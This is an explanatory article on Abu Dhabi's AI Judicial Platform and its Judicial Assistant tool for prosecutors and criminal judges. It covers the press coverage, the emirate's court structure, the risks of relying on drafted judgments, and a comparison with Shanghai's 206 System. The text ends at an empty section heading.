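# Abu Dhabi's AI platform for judicial decisions

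## The July 2026 announcement and the courts it concerns

The AI Judicial Platform is a project to bring artificial intelligence into the courts and prosecution offices of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two government bodies behind it are the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department (ADJD), which runs the emirate's courts and public prosecution, and the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), which handles digital services and AI for the Abu Dhabi government. ADJD announced the project on 28 July 2026 and billed it as the world's first integrated system of its kind. Whether it is the first depends on what courts elsewhere already use. The first phase went into operation on 28 September, according to Aletihad's *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026).

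### What ADJD announced

WAM, the UAE's state news agency, released the announcement, which Aletihad carried at 10:36 that morning as *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department to implement world's first AI judicial platform* (2026). Despite the grand headline, the announcement covered only preparations. ADJD and DGE had held coordination meetings on how to implement the project, and a joint steering committee under Counsellor Yousef Saeed Al Abri, ADJD's undersecretary, had discussed a proposed work plan. ADJD expected the first phase to begin in September and the rest to follow in steps over 18 months, ending around March 2028 if the 18 months start in September.

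ADJD gave few details of what the platform would do. It said the platform would support judicial and legal decision-making "under full human supervision and validation", make procedures more efficient and keep judicial work accurate and consistent. Al Abri spoke of an integrated suite of smart solutions for various stages of litigation. The text Aletihad printed includes no supplier, budget, testing plan, list of functions or indication of which courts would go first. Only the word "validation" points to a procedure, since it implies that somebody checks an output before it counts. ADJD did not specify in July who would do the checking or what they would check against.

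DGE's part in this fits its job of carrying out Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027. The emirate set up the department by a law of 2023, which is listed in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* puts the strategy's funding at 13 billion dirhams (about 3.5 billion US dollars). Al Abri also chairs an ADJD committee on the use of AI in judicial and notary services, whose agenda included closer cooperation with DGE, according to Gulf News' *New digital systems automate prosecutions, travel bans and enforcement procedures*.

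The same day, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister of the UAE, posted on X about "the launch of the world's first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform" and called it a new global achievement for the country. Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed* (2026), which gives the post in English and Arabic, is time-stamped 10:52, sixteen minutes after the WAM text. The post is a few lines long and does not mention September, the 18 months, Abu Dhabi or human supervision.

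The two statements are consistent if "launch" means the start of the project rather than the release of a working system, which was still two months away.

### How the press retold it

Many readers did take it that way, and a newsroom's choice of verb depended largely on which of the two statements it started from. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reproduces the WAM text almost word for word, with a headline in the future tense. The Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty also worked from WAM, and its *WAM* (2026) keeps both the tense and the meaning, describing a platform that will start work and help people make decisions.

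Gulf News, a Dubai daily, led with the post. Its report, which LexisNexis (2026) summarised in a digest of regional legal news, said Sheikh Mansour had announced the launch, and others then repeated that the platform had launched. In the trade press, Chakraborty (2026), in *UAE Launches AI-Powered Judicial Platform*, cited Gulf News for the statement that the UAE "has launched" the system. The law firm HSF Kramer told its clients as fact that the UAE launched it on 28 July. Other outlets described the platform as both launched and yet to start. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, said in a single sentence that the UAE has launched a platform that should start working in September. Le Matin's *Les Émirats lancent la première plateforme judiciaire d'intelligence artificielle au monde* (2026) uses the present tense in its headline but gives a September launch in its summary. The Arabic press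 was also inconsistent. Emarat Al Youm's *منصور بن زايد* (2026) opens with the chairman announcing the launch, then describes the coordination meetings and the proposed plan. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unveils AI-Powered Judicial Platform, Rollout Begins in Sept* used a better verb, "unveils", and added that nobody had independently verified the claim to be first.

The platform belongs to the judiciary of one emirate, and nothing in the WAM text indicates that it covers the federal courts or Dubai's. Nearly all of the English-language reports also described it as a UAE project. Sheikh Mansour's post encouraged this by referring to the UAE's record of accomplishments, and reports on the post introduced him by his federal offices, although the relevant office here is his chairmanship of ADJD.

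Translation changed the wording on human control more than it changed the date. Life.ru's *Первый в мире судебный ИИ заработает в Абу-Даби в сентябре* (2026) cites WAM as saying that the system will be under the strict control of human operators. The phrase "supervision and validation" at least suggests a person with the authority to reject what the machine produces, whereas an operator runs the machine. Erin (2026), in *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*, quoted WAM's phrase about full human supervision correctly but said the system was meant to make judicial decisions, where WAM had said it would support them. Тітаренко's Ukrainian article for the technology site Gagadget, *Феміда на алгоритмах*, departed furthest from WAM's wording. It said the algorithms would in effect prepare court decisions, and the summary attached to it said AI would start issuing rulings, under human supervision,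 the following year. Erin and Тітаренко both mistakenly refer to a "Ministry of Justice" of Abu Dhabi and to a start in September of the following year, so one of them probably drew on the other, or both on a third report. The wrong year may come from the Arabic phrase for "next September", which on 28 July 2026 meant the September that began five weeks later.

Titarenko also predicted that the human judge would become a kind of editor who signs a machine's draft. This prediction deserves more credit than the summary. The official WAM text contained nothing like it, but drafting judgments is among the functions that ADJD put into operation in September, so on this point Titarenko's loose report was closer to the eventual system than the WAM text was.

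The same goes for the list of features in most press accounts. According to the LexisNexis summary of Gulf News, the platform analyses case files and documents, gives instant access to legislation, finds and compares precedents, produces recommendations and analytical reports, and helps draft memoranda and other judicial documents. WAM's text of 28 July includes none of these features. Scottish Legal News' *UAE launches world's first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform* and HSF Kramer give lists so similar to this one that the three should count as one source. Gulf News cited unnamed officials as saying that the system would not replace judges, and unnamed experts as forecasting lower costs and shorter trials. The list was probably a fair account of what officials had in mind, but it is very weak evidence of what existed in July.

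### Federal courts, emirate courts and a common-law enclave

The UAE has both federal and local courts. *Federal Decree-Law of 2022 On the Federal Judicial Authority* (UAE Legislation, 2022) defines a federal judiciary made up of the federal courts and the Federal Public Prosecution. A federal law of 1978 moved the powers of local judicial authorities in some emirates to federal courts (Legal Wires), while other emirates kept their own courts or built them later. Dubai has its own courts and public prosecution under a judicial authority that its ruler reorganised in 2016 (Khaleej Times). Sharjah's ruler has also issued a law on a judicial authority there (*Ruler of Sharjah issues law regulating judicial authority in Sharjah*, Sheikh Dr. Sultan Al Qasimi's website). A federal law of 2019 governs relations between the federal and local judiciaries, and is listed in the contents of the official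 volume of the constitution (*دستور دولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة*, UAE Ministry of Justice).

Abu Dhabi is one of the emirates with their own courts, but those courts apply mostly federal law in criminal cases. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Laws/Legislation in Abu Dhabi* describes a civil-law system, based on written codes, in which federal statutes govern criminal law and the emirate's own laws and decrees cover local matters. An Abu Dhabi judge in a theft case therefore applies the federal penal code and the federal Criminal Procedures Law of 2022, as a judge in Dubai would. A system that searches the law would need to include both federal and local legislation.

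Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone within the emirate, is a separate jurisdiction that is easy to confuse with ADJD's. It applies English common law to civil and commercial disputes and has its own courts, which work in English. ADGM advertises itself as an independent legal jurisdiction, and its courts are not part of ADJD. Federal criminal law still applies in the zone, but ADGM's courts do not try crimes, so they would not use a tool for Abu Dhabi's prosecutors and criminal judges.

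### The department that holds both judges and prosecutors

Abu Dhabi's courts and prosecution both belong to the Abu Dhabi Judicial Department (ADJD), whereas in many countries they belong to separate institutions. The emirate created ADJD by Law No. 23 of 2006, with Sheikh Mansour at its head, according to Naukrigulf's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department*, a profile on a recruitment site. Law No. 6 of 2024, published in Abu Dhabi Government's *الجريدة الرسمية* (2024), the official gazette, sets out the department's structure in detail. The Department of Government Enablement's *Law No. (8) of 2025 Concerning Human Resources* (2025) cites the 2024 law as the law on the Judicial Department.

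Under Article 2 the department answers directly to the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, who appoints its chairman by decree. The next chapter sets up the courts in three tiers, with criminal, civil and commercial, family and administrative circuits in the lower two. Article 21 sets up a public prosecution under an Attorney General. Its members are subordinate to their superiors in order of rank, and all of them answer to the department's chairman. A decree in the same issue of the gazette appoints judges and prosecutors "in the Judicial Department". An earlier law on prisons, in Abu Dhabi Government (2023), likewise refers to the "courts and prosecution offices of the Judicial Department". Prosecutors and judges therefore work for the same department, and both get the platform from the same supplier.

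The law still treats judges and prosecutors differently. Article 30 makes judges independent, subject only to the law and their consciences, and has no such sentence for prosecutors. A Judicial Council deals with the appointment, promotion and transfer of judges. The head of the Court of Cassation, the emirate's highest court, presides over it, and the Attorney General and the department's undersecretary are members by right. Promotions take effect by decision of the department's chairman, on the Council's recommendation, and the inspectors who assess judges and prosecutors report to the chairman. Judges in Abu Dhabi therefore decide cases free of instructions, but the department that introduces the platform has considerable influence over their careers. Under this law, the undersecretary, who heads the platform's steering committee, must be chosen from the emirate's Emirati judges.

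The chairman may also move judges into prosecutor posts and prosecutors into judge posts. Both groups take the same oath, nearly always before the chairman. The National (2026) reported a June 2026 ceremony at which 23 new judges and prosecutors swore it before Sheikh Mansour. The law's collective term for the two groups is "members of the judicial authority". ADJD promises that a member of the judiciary will always make the final decision, but that member may be a prosecutor.

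Article 19 of the 2024 law allows the department to appoint assistant judges at the courts of first instance. These are people who help a trial judge study and prepare a case, within limits the judge sets, and who can become judges themselves after two years. They could be confused with the Judicial Assistant, the software tool that opened the platform's first phase, because it has nearly the same name and does some of the same work.

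It is hard to tell from the published figures how many criminal cases this concerns. The Law Reporters' *Abu Dhabi Courts Record 98% Case Completion Rate in First Half* (2025) gives 21,532 cases for the courts of Abu Dhabi city in the first half of 2025, 7,344 for Al Ain and 546 for Al Dhafra, the emirate's two other regions. But the Abu Dhabi city figure is exactly the sum of the cases in three specialised courts, one for commercial matters, one for labour matters, and one for family, civil and administrative matters, so it seems to leave out criminal cases altogether.

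### From complaint to final judgment

A criminal case usually begins with a complaint to the police or the prosecution. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), victims can submit evidence on request and claim compensation, but the Public Prosecution alone conducts the case. Prosecutors question the suspect and the witnesses and may order detention before trial. For many suspects, the most important decision comes at the end of the investigation, when prosecutors, rather than a judge, either close the file or send the accused to court with a charge.

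The trial takes place in a criminal circuit of a court of first instance. The proceedings are in Arabic, with an interpreter for those who need one. Hearings are public unless legislation or the court provides otherwise, and the court always pronounces its judgment in public. Article 13 of the Abu Dhabi Government text requires every judgment to include its reasons, so whoever drafts a judgment writes the reasons as well as the result.

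Both the convicted person and the prosecution can take a judgment to a court of appeal, which can re-examine the facts. The next level is the Court of Cassation in Abu Dhabi city, where three judges examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The Ruler must ratify a death sentence before it can be carried out, and can pardon a convicted person or reduce the penalty on a proposal from the department's chairman.

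Earlier judgments carry more weight in this system than one might expect under civil law. If a circuit of the Court of Cassation wants to abandon a principle from the court's earlier judgments, or finds that those judgments contradict each other, it must refer the question to a panel of nine judges, six of whom must agree before the court abandons the principle. The president can also refer the matter to two such panels sitting together, in which case thirteen judges must agree. A lower-court judge who overlooks a settled principle therefore risks reversal, so searching for precedents is important.

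### Language models, retrieval and invented citations

In July, ADJD did not say what kind of AI it planned to use. A system that drafts judgments and cites laws almost certainly contains a language model, very likely connected to a search function. The problems of AI in court mostly come from how these two work.

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text and produces text in answer to a request. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions a little better. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. To answer a request, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can summarise a case file or write in the style of a court because it has learned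 the patterns of many such documents. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Aisha, an assistant developed by the federal Ministry of Justice, uses this type of generative AI to draft court applications. On its own, a language model may reproduce an article of the penal code correctly, but it does so from learned patterns, without looking the article up.

In a retrieval system, the operator first gathers a fixed collection, for instance all statutes in force and the judgments of the Court of Cassation, and software divides it into passages and indexes them. The index can work by keywords or by meaning. To index by meaning, the software turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a judge asks whether the penalty for theft is higher if the thief is an employee, the software finds the passages closest to the question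 and gives them to the language model together with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and can cite the one behind each statement, which makes the answer easier to check. The operator can also replace a repealed article without retraining the model. But the search can miss the passage that decides the case or return an outdated one, and the model can misinterpret a passage that the search found correctly.

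An invented citation is a reference to a law or judgment that does not exist. Language models produce them because citations follow a pattern of court, number, year and party names, and a model that has seen thousands can write one that looks real but refers to no judgment. The only way to detect it is to look it up. In *Arabyads Holding Ltd v Gulrez Alam Marghoob Alam*, the ADGM Courts confirmed that lawyers who submit AI-generated authorities without verifying them may have to pay the resulting wasted costs themselves, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports. That ruling concerns lawyers in the common-law enclave. If an invented citation gets into a draft judgment in an ADJD court, the judge has to catch it.

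## What the platform does and the automation it builds on

On 28 September 2026, ADJD and DGE announced that the first phase of the AI Judicial Platform was in operation, which met the target date ADJD had set itself. The phase began with the Judicial Assistant, a tool for prosecutors and criminal judges.

Much of the rest repeated the July announcement. Emarat Al Youm reported the same claim that the platform was the first integrated system of its kind, and the same promise of full human supervision and validation. But ADJD now emphasized speed more. In July it had promised accuracy, consistency and more efficient procedures. In September it promised "the highest degrees of accuracy, speed and consistency", and Al Abri said that combining the technology with judicial experience would shorten procedures.

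Al Abri also called the first phase a pillar of the 18-month programme. In July the steering committee had discussed a platform "across the full judicial workflow", according to Aletihad, so ADJD probably plans to expand beyond criminal cases at some point.

The Arabic reports use the phrase "actual operation", which suggests that prosecutors and judges are using the tool on real cases. It is unclear how many are, because the phrase could describe a tool that every prosecutor uses or one that a dozen people use for one type of offence.

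ADJD does not seem to have released any figures on use or results by early December. In late November the Abu Dhabi government was preparing to show more than 80 AI projects, under the theme of saving people time, at GITEX 2026, a large technology fair in Dubai. The summary in Aletihad's *أبوظبي تستعرض 80 مشروعاً ومبادرة مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي في «جيتكس 2026»* (2026) does not mention the courts. That is weak evidence of anything, since two months is a short time to collect results from criminal cases.

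### The Judicial Assistant

Aletihad reported on the day of the launch that the Judicial Assistant helps members of the judiciary in the Public Prosecution and the criminal courts analyse certain types of case, recommends decisions, and drafts judgments that cite legislation and earlier rulings. The member of the judiciary makes the final decision, based on professional judgement and the law. The recommendations are not binding and, according to ADJD, do not affect the independence of the decision.

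Prosecutors and judges therefore use the same tool, possibly on the same case. If it misreads a witness statement during the investigation, it may recommend a charge partly on that basis. If the prosecutor accepts the recommendation, the judge may then use the tool to analyse the same file. It could easily repeat the mistake, and the judge might take the match between its analysis and the prosecutor's charge as confirmation. ADJD could reduce this risk by giving judges and prosecutors separately configured versions, but it is not clear whether it has done so.

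The Arabic word for "certain" in "certain types of case" can also mean "specified", so ADJD has presumably drawn up a list. Which types are on it matters a great deal, because some cases require much more judgment than others. In a speeding case, the main evidence may be a camera reading, and the law may leave little to decide beyond the amount of the fine. In an assault case where two witnesses contradict each other, somebody has to decide whom to believe, which is hard to do well from a written file. A careful department would start with frequent offences and simple facts.

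It is also unclear which material the tool analyses. A criminal file can hold police reports, records of questioning, medical findings, photographs and phone messages. A system that used only the prosecution's written summary would be much easier to build than one that processed all of this material, but it would analyse only the prosecution's account of the evidence.

The summary lists recommending decisions (*qarar*) and drafting judgments (*hukm*) as separate functions. Legal Arabic generally uses the first word for decisions and orders, including a prosecutor's, and the second for a court's judgment. This could mean that the tool recommends decisions mainly to prosecutors, such as closing a file or sending it to court, and drafts judgments for judges. It could also mean that judges get a recommended verdict or sentence as well.

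Drafting a judgment and recommending an outcome may differ less than they seem to, because a draft judgment has to end in a conviction or an acquittal. Software that produces a complete draft from the case file before the judge has chosen an outcome has recommended one, even if the draft isn't labelled as a recommendation. The software's work is only clerical if the judge decides first and then asks for the text.

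The citations in a draft are useful to a judge who looks them up, but a real citation may not support the sentence it follows.

ADJD says the recommendations are non-binding and leave judges' independence untouched. It can make them non-binding by declaring them so, but it cannot guarantee judges' independence the same way, because that depends on how judges behave when a machine has already proposed an answer.

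### Earlier tools at the department

Software was filling in parts of ADJD's judgments well before September. In 2022 the department had a machine-learning programme that followed criminal cases and entered data into draft judgments. Entering a name, case number or hearing date is very different from writing the reasons for a conviction, but the programme still put software-prepared text into documents that judges sign.

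On 30 June 2026, ADJD's committee on AI in judicial and notary services, led by Al Abri, discussed a closer predecessor, a "legal assistant for judgments", according to the state news agency's report in Al Bayan, a Dubai daily. The Judicial Assistant, launched three months later, has almost the same name and appears to have the same function. The two are probably one project, or one grew out of the other, although ADJD has not confirmed this. If so, work on the tool began before ADJD announced the platform in July, which would help explain how the platform went from coordination meetings to operation in two months.

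The committee discussed much else that day:

- a smart assistant to help notaries complete transactions;
- further development of the Public Prosecution's computer system;
- AI in the department's messaging systems and phone app;
- dashboards and interactive reports that would help courts make decisions and give them performance indicators;
- AI tools that would analyse complaints and pass them to the right office;
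- changes to the auction system.

It also covered information security and work with the responsible authorities to protect ADJD's digital services. Security matters more for a tool that reads criminal files than for an auction site, but the report does not link this work to any particular project.

The performance indicators could affect how judges use the Judicial Assistant. If a court's dashboard shows how many days each judge takes per case, a judge who is behind has a reason to accept the assistant's draft quickly. It is not known whether ADJD's indicators measure individual judges.

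Notary work was an obvious place to start using AI because most of it consists of standard documents. In the first half of 2025, ADJD completed more than 47,000 public notary transactions, over 10,000 private notary transactions, 27,525 authentications and 3,047 marriage contracts, according to Gulf News, which described the notary platform as AI-enabled. These figures cover everything the service handled and do not measure how much of the work AI did, or how well.

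At GITEX in October 2024, ADJD presented judicial and notary services that it said used AI, according to a press release on the business news site Zawya. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department adopts AI-driven projects for correctional centres* describes plans for 2026 that include a system linking inmates directly with the judicial system so that they can exercise their legal rights. Departments often use "AI" for any recent software, and the published descriptions of these older services are too general to show which of them use a language model, or any machine learning.

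### Orders that software issues alone

ADJD also runs systems in which no person makes the decision. On 8 June 2026, seven weeks before the platform's announcement, Al Abri said that the department had automated many judicial and notary services and delivered them "fully and automatically without human intervention". For example, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026), software issues the orders that lift a search notice or cancel a travel ban or arrest warrant as soon as a person pays a fine.

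Gulf News reported the same meeting with the wording "without direct human intervention". The state news agency's text does not include "direct", but the addition is fair because people wrote the rules that the software follows. The Gulf News headline overstated the automation by saying that new systems "automate prosecutions", while the article describes only the automatic processing of requests to the prosecution and orders that follow a payment.

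ADJD has not described how these automated orders work internally, but any such system needs roughly the same steps. When a court imposes a fine, the case system records the amount and any restriction that depends on it. When the person pays, the payment system sends back a reference number and the sum paid. The software compares this sum with the debt and, if nothing remains to pay, generates the cancellation order and sends it to the authorities that enforce the restriction. An ordinary program with a single condition can do this without AI, and it is easier to test than a language model because it always gives the same result for the same data.

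Judging evidence is different from checking a record. Two clerks who look at the court's records will agree on whether somebody has paid 2,000 dirhams. But when a man has taken a phone from a café table, a judge has to decide whether he meant to steal it or thought it was his own. The judge infers this from what the man did next, what he said when questioned and whether the owner's account makes sense, and two careful judges may disagree. After a conviction, the judge often has to choose a sentence from a range that the law allows. Programmers cannot write these decisions as conditions that are either met or not, so a system that recommends decisions or drafts judgments uses a model trained on examples instead.

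Errors in the payment system are also easier to detect than errors in a recommended conviction. A clerk may enter a payment under the wrong file number, or the software may cancel the wrong warrant if the person is also wanted in a second case. Someone can find such an error by checking the records and can usually correct it by issuing a new order. An error in a recommended conviction can go unnoticed when the reasons read well, and the defendant bears the consequences. The payment system's orders also remove a burden from the person concerned. Someone whose travel ban is lifted within a minute is better off than someone who has paid but still cannot board a plane because an official has not yet processed the file. Leaving humans out of these orders is a clear improvement as long as the data are right.

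Some of ADJD's other automation is less clearly harmless. Its systems automatically open enforcement files for all tenancy-related requests. A person who has won a claim uses an enforcement file to get the court to make the other side comply, so opening one can be the first step towards collecting a debt or evicting a tenant. The software also pays out money to the people who applied for enforcement, and a mistaken payment may be hard to recover. These steps still follow from an earlier decision, but speeding them up helps one party at the other's expense.

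The first item in Al Abri's list, "processing requests submitted to the Public Prosecution and criminal courts", is the least clear. Some requests, such as one for a copy of a judgment, don't need a judge, but others, such as one for release from detention before trial, do. "Processing" could mean that software registers a request and forwards it to the right person, which leaves little to object to. It could also mean that software grants or refuses requests that call for judgement, in which case some of ADJD's criminal work was already fully automatic before the platform existed. The first reading is more likely because the other examples all depend on a payment, but the text allows both.

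The July promise of full human supervision is consistent with this as long as it covers the platform and the automated orders remain outside the platform. It is uncertain how long they will. A platform for the whole judicial workflow would sooner or later have to connect with the systems for fines and enforcement, and "full" supervision could then no longer apply to every order. ADJD would need a rule for which decisions software may make alone and which require a person. At its June meeting, the committee focused on "clear operational controls" to keep the use of these systems within UAE law and reviewed training plans for judicial and administrative staff. The controls may include such a rule, but the reports of the meeting do not list them.

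The sorting will be hardest for minor offences. If judges accept the Judicial Assistant's recommendation in nearly every case of a simple type, someone will eventually propose dropping the review to save time. The acceptance rate alone would not justify that, because judges who hardly check the output would produce the same rate as judges who check it carefully and find it correct.

### How fast the courts already were

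ADJD has published average case times that provide a baseline for any claim that the platform makes justice faster. In 2025, its courts took an average of 39 days to decide a case at first instance and 26 days on appeal, said Hazza Abdullah Al Harithi, ADJD's head of planning and performance, in Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launched 108 initiatives to eliminate government bureaucracy*. A case that took the average time at both levels would take 65 days, not counting the time between the judgment and the appeal.

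These times are short, which limits how much time the platform can save. The time from the start of a case to judgment includes waiting for hearings, for notices to reach the parties, for expert reports and for the defence to prepare. The Judicial Assistant can shorten only the reading and the writing. If, for illustration, these take four of the 39 days, halving them would reduce the average to 37 days, or by about 5%. The tool could still be worth having if it let judges hear more cases or spend longer on difficult ones, but those benefits would hardly show in the average time to judgment.

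The averages have other weaknesses as a baseline. Al Harithi gave them for first-instance and appeal cases in general, so they do not show how long criminal cases take. They also appear to measure time in court, which would leave out the investigation, where prosecutors use the tool. Al Harithi called the 2025 figures a notable improvement on the year before, so the courts were already getting faster before the platform started. If the 2027 average is 35 days, some or all of the difference may come from whatever caused that earlier improvement.

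According to a press release on Zawya, ADJD processed more than 223,000 electronic applications in the first quarter of 2026, 6% more than a year earlier. Of these, 195,000 were civil and 27,000 criminal. The department also held 153,000 remote hearings, an increase of 16%. Digital attestations rose by 405% to 637,000, which implies about 126,000 in the same quarter of 2025.

The 27,000 criminal applications come to around 300 a day, but one case can generate several applications, and a request to lift a travel ban may count as an application. The number of prosecutions and trials in which the Judicial Assistant could play a part is therefore unknown, and probably much smaller. Much of ADJD's digital growth, such as the rise in remote hearings and attestations, took place before the platform and is unrelated to recommending decisions.

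ADJD is introducing the platform in steps, which allows a better test than comparing yearly averages. While some offices or circuits have the Judicial Assistant and others are still waiting, the department could compare the same types of case in both groups over the same months. It would have to record how much time prosecutors and judges spend on each case and how often higher courts overturn the result, since additional appeals could take more time than the tool saves. ADJD would need to start collecting the data early, because the comparison is possible only until every office has the tool.

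### The plan for an "AI-native" government

The platform is a small part of Abu Dhabi's plan to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The digital strategy's budget of 13 billion dirhams covers the whole government, and the courts' share has not been published. In September 2025, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced that AI was "reaching operational scale" in all government departments.

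Most of what the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) has shown concerns everyday services, centred on TAMM, the emirate's single platform for dealing with the government. TAMM's AI assistant can complete more than 1,100 public and private services. Gulf News reports in *No papers, no documents, no lawyers* that a feature called "Self-Driven Government" renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine medical appointments without human intervention. In October 2025, DGE also launched "AI-in-a-box", which lets every government employee build AI tools without writing code (Department of Government Enablement, 2025).

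ADJD's automated orders fit this programme well, since cancelling a travel ban after a payment is much like renewing a licence. The Judicial Assistant fits much less well. Someone renewing a licence and the office handling it want the same outcome, and both gain if it happens sooner. In a criminal case, the prosecution and the defendant usually want opposite outcomes, and the defendant may have good reason to want the court to take its time.

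The government's target year is 2027, but the platform's 18-month schedule runs into 2028. Abu Dhabi could count the courts as "AI-native" before the last phase is complete, since departments don't have to pass a fixed test to earn the term. A target based on a date and a claim to be first tends to reward launching systems, and it gives ADJD no particular reason to publish how often the Judicial Assistant is wrong.

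In October 2026, DGE published a report on what it calls the paradox of the leaner workforce, in which people make fewer decisions as AI takes over routine tasks, but each decision matters more. Aletihad summarised the conclusion as a greater role for humans in decision-making. That pattern describes the automated orders quite accurately, because officials no longer decide those cases and can spend their time on others. It describes the Judicial Assistant less well, because every judgment still needs a judge. The number of decisions stays the same, but the judge does less work on each one before signing.

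The federal authorities have their own AI projects, which are easy to confuse with ADJD's. In 2025 they demonstrated a "court of the future", which Gulf News described in its headline as having no papers, no documents and no lawyers. The article also covers Abu Dhabi's TAMM, which makes the confusion more likely, but the demonstration was federal and is not evidence of what the Judicial Assistant can do.

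### Facts that are still missing

Neither the July announcement nor Aletihad's summary of the Judicial Assistant contains the facts that an outsider would need in order to judge the tool. ADJD may have given some of them elsewhere. The main ones are these:

- The model and its supplier. If ADJD named the model, researchers could test it on Arabic legal questions without any access to the courts. The federal prosecution has been more open on this point. It named the company AI71 as its partner for a virtual assistant for prosecutors, as a press release on Zawya shows, and the company Presight as its partner for a legal translation model, according to Gulf News' *UAE Public Prosecution launches 'Bayan' Smart Translation Centre*. DGE has a partnership with Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, but the Department of Government Enablement (2026) said that it would begin with procurement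 and human resources. It would be a guess to name any of these companies as the supplier of the Judicial Assistant.

- The types of case. Without the list, nobody outside ADJD can tell whether the tool deals with parking offences or with crimes that carry long prison sentences, and a defendant cannot know whether it is likely to have played a part.

- The training data. If ADJD trained or adjusted the model on its own past judgments, the recommendations will tend to follow past practice. That would help consistency, but it would also preserve any habit of treating some groups of defendants more harshly.

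- Error rates. A single percentage would not be enough. An invented citation, an overlooked precedent and a wrong recommendation are separate failures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. For recommendations there is also the problem of deciding what counts as an error, since agreement with the judge proves little if the judge saw the recommendation first.

- Tests before the launch. The two months between the announcement and the start of operation are very little time for a trial on real case files, unless the testing began earlier under the "legal assistant for judgments" project.

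- Logs. The important question is whether the system stores each recommendation and draft along with the version that the judge finally signed. With such a record ADJD could count how often judges change the result, find the types of case in which they never do, and trace an error back to its source when a higher court overturns a judgment. If the system keeps only the signed text, ADJD will have no way of showing that the promised human validation took place.

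## Whether it is the world's first: AI in other countries' courts

Chinese courts and prosecutors were using AI for most of what the Judicial Assistant does years before ADJD announced the platform. If the platform is a first, it is because of how it combines these functions, so the "world's first" claim depends largely on what "integrated" means.

The official wording varies. ADJD used "integrated", while Sheikh Mansour used "fully integrated" in his post. Emarat Al Youm's report on the September launch used the Arabic word *mutakamila*, which can mean either "integrated" or "complete". ADJD also added the words "of its kind", which make the claim easier to defend because ADJD can define the kind as narrowly as it needs to.

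The claim that the platform is the world's first is easier to test in parts. The platform would clearly be new if no earlier AI system had analysed case files, recommended outcomes, drafted judgments or covered a case from start to finish, or if courts elsewhere had only experimented with such tools. One earlier example is enough to refute each part, so testing the claim doesn't require surveying every country's courts.

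### Shanghai's 206 System

The closest predecessor is the 206 System, which police, prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use in criminal cases. The city's High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company known for speech recognition. *China*, a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, reports that more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution and police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards the software should apply.

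Shanghai was testing the system by mid-2017. Zhou (2017), in *AI takes a look at legal evidence*, reported that technicians had entered information from 17,000 old case files, judgments and other documents. In about a month of tests, the system reviewed 60 cases, including homicides, burglaries and telephone fraud, and correctly identified 48 flaws in the evidence. The count comes from the court that built the system, and it would be more informative with the number of flaws the system missed.

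In the simplest check, the software looks in the file for each item of evidence that the type of offence requires. By January 2019 the software contained guides to collecting evidence for 102 common types of case, along with questioning plans for the police, according to China Daily. It also compares statements and can point out contradictions between a suspect's confessions, according to Global Times' *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*.

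These checks catch missing and inconsistent evidence, but they are much weaker against false evidence that is complete and consistent. The Blavatnik School of Government cites a Shanghai police officer who said in 2019 that the software made it impossible for the police to create false evidence. That claim is surely too strong, since a false confession that contains every required detail and never changes would pass both checks.

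The system learns from past judgments to propose sentences. It extracts the penalties the law allows, the usual starting point for the offence, the sentence the court imposed and the circumstances that raised or lowered it. When a prosecutor enters the details of a new case, the system returns similar cases, a suggestion on whether to detain the suspect and a predicted sentence. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect.

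Prosecutors may also show the prediction to a suspect when they negotiate a guilty plea. They might explain that the system predicts three to five years in prison and that they would recommend a sentence at the lower end of that range if the suspect pleads guilty now. Suspects enter such pleas in 87% of criminal cases in China, so where prosecutors do this, the prediction can influence the outcome before a judge sees the file.

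The system had helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases by April 2019, according to Shanghai Law Society figures in Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). That is about 1,500 a month since July 2017. According to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*, Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate People's Court became the first court to adopt it formally when it used the system at a trial in January 2019. The software is now in its fourth version. Courts and prosecutors in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other provinces have similar iFlytek systems.

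The best figures on its effect come from academics rather than the court. Wu and Lin's 2025 journal article, *Access to technology, access to justice*, used data from Shanghai's prosecution service and found that cases handled with the system took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors proposed with its help, against 65.6% of those proposed without it.

Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases, which would have gone faster anyway. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because the system gives its sentencing recommendations to judges too. If a prosecutor and a judge follow the same recommendation, they will agree more often whether or not the sentence is good.

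The 206 System is also evidence against much of the claim about integration. Global Times reported that it connects data from the police, the prosecution and the courts. In January 2019 a court official told China Daily that the system had provided "full-course" assistance at a trial, and it was described in the same report as "an integrated AI assistive system for criminal cases". Seven and a half years later, ADJD used almost the same word as "integrated" for its own project.

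### Software that proposes sentences

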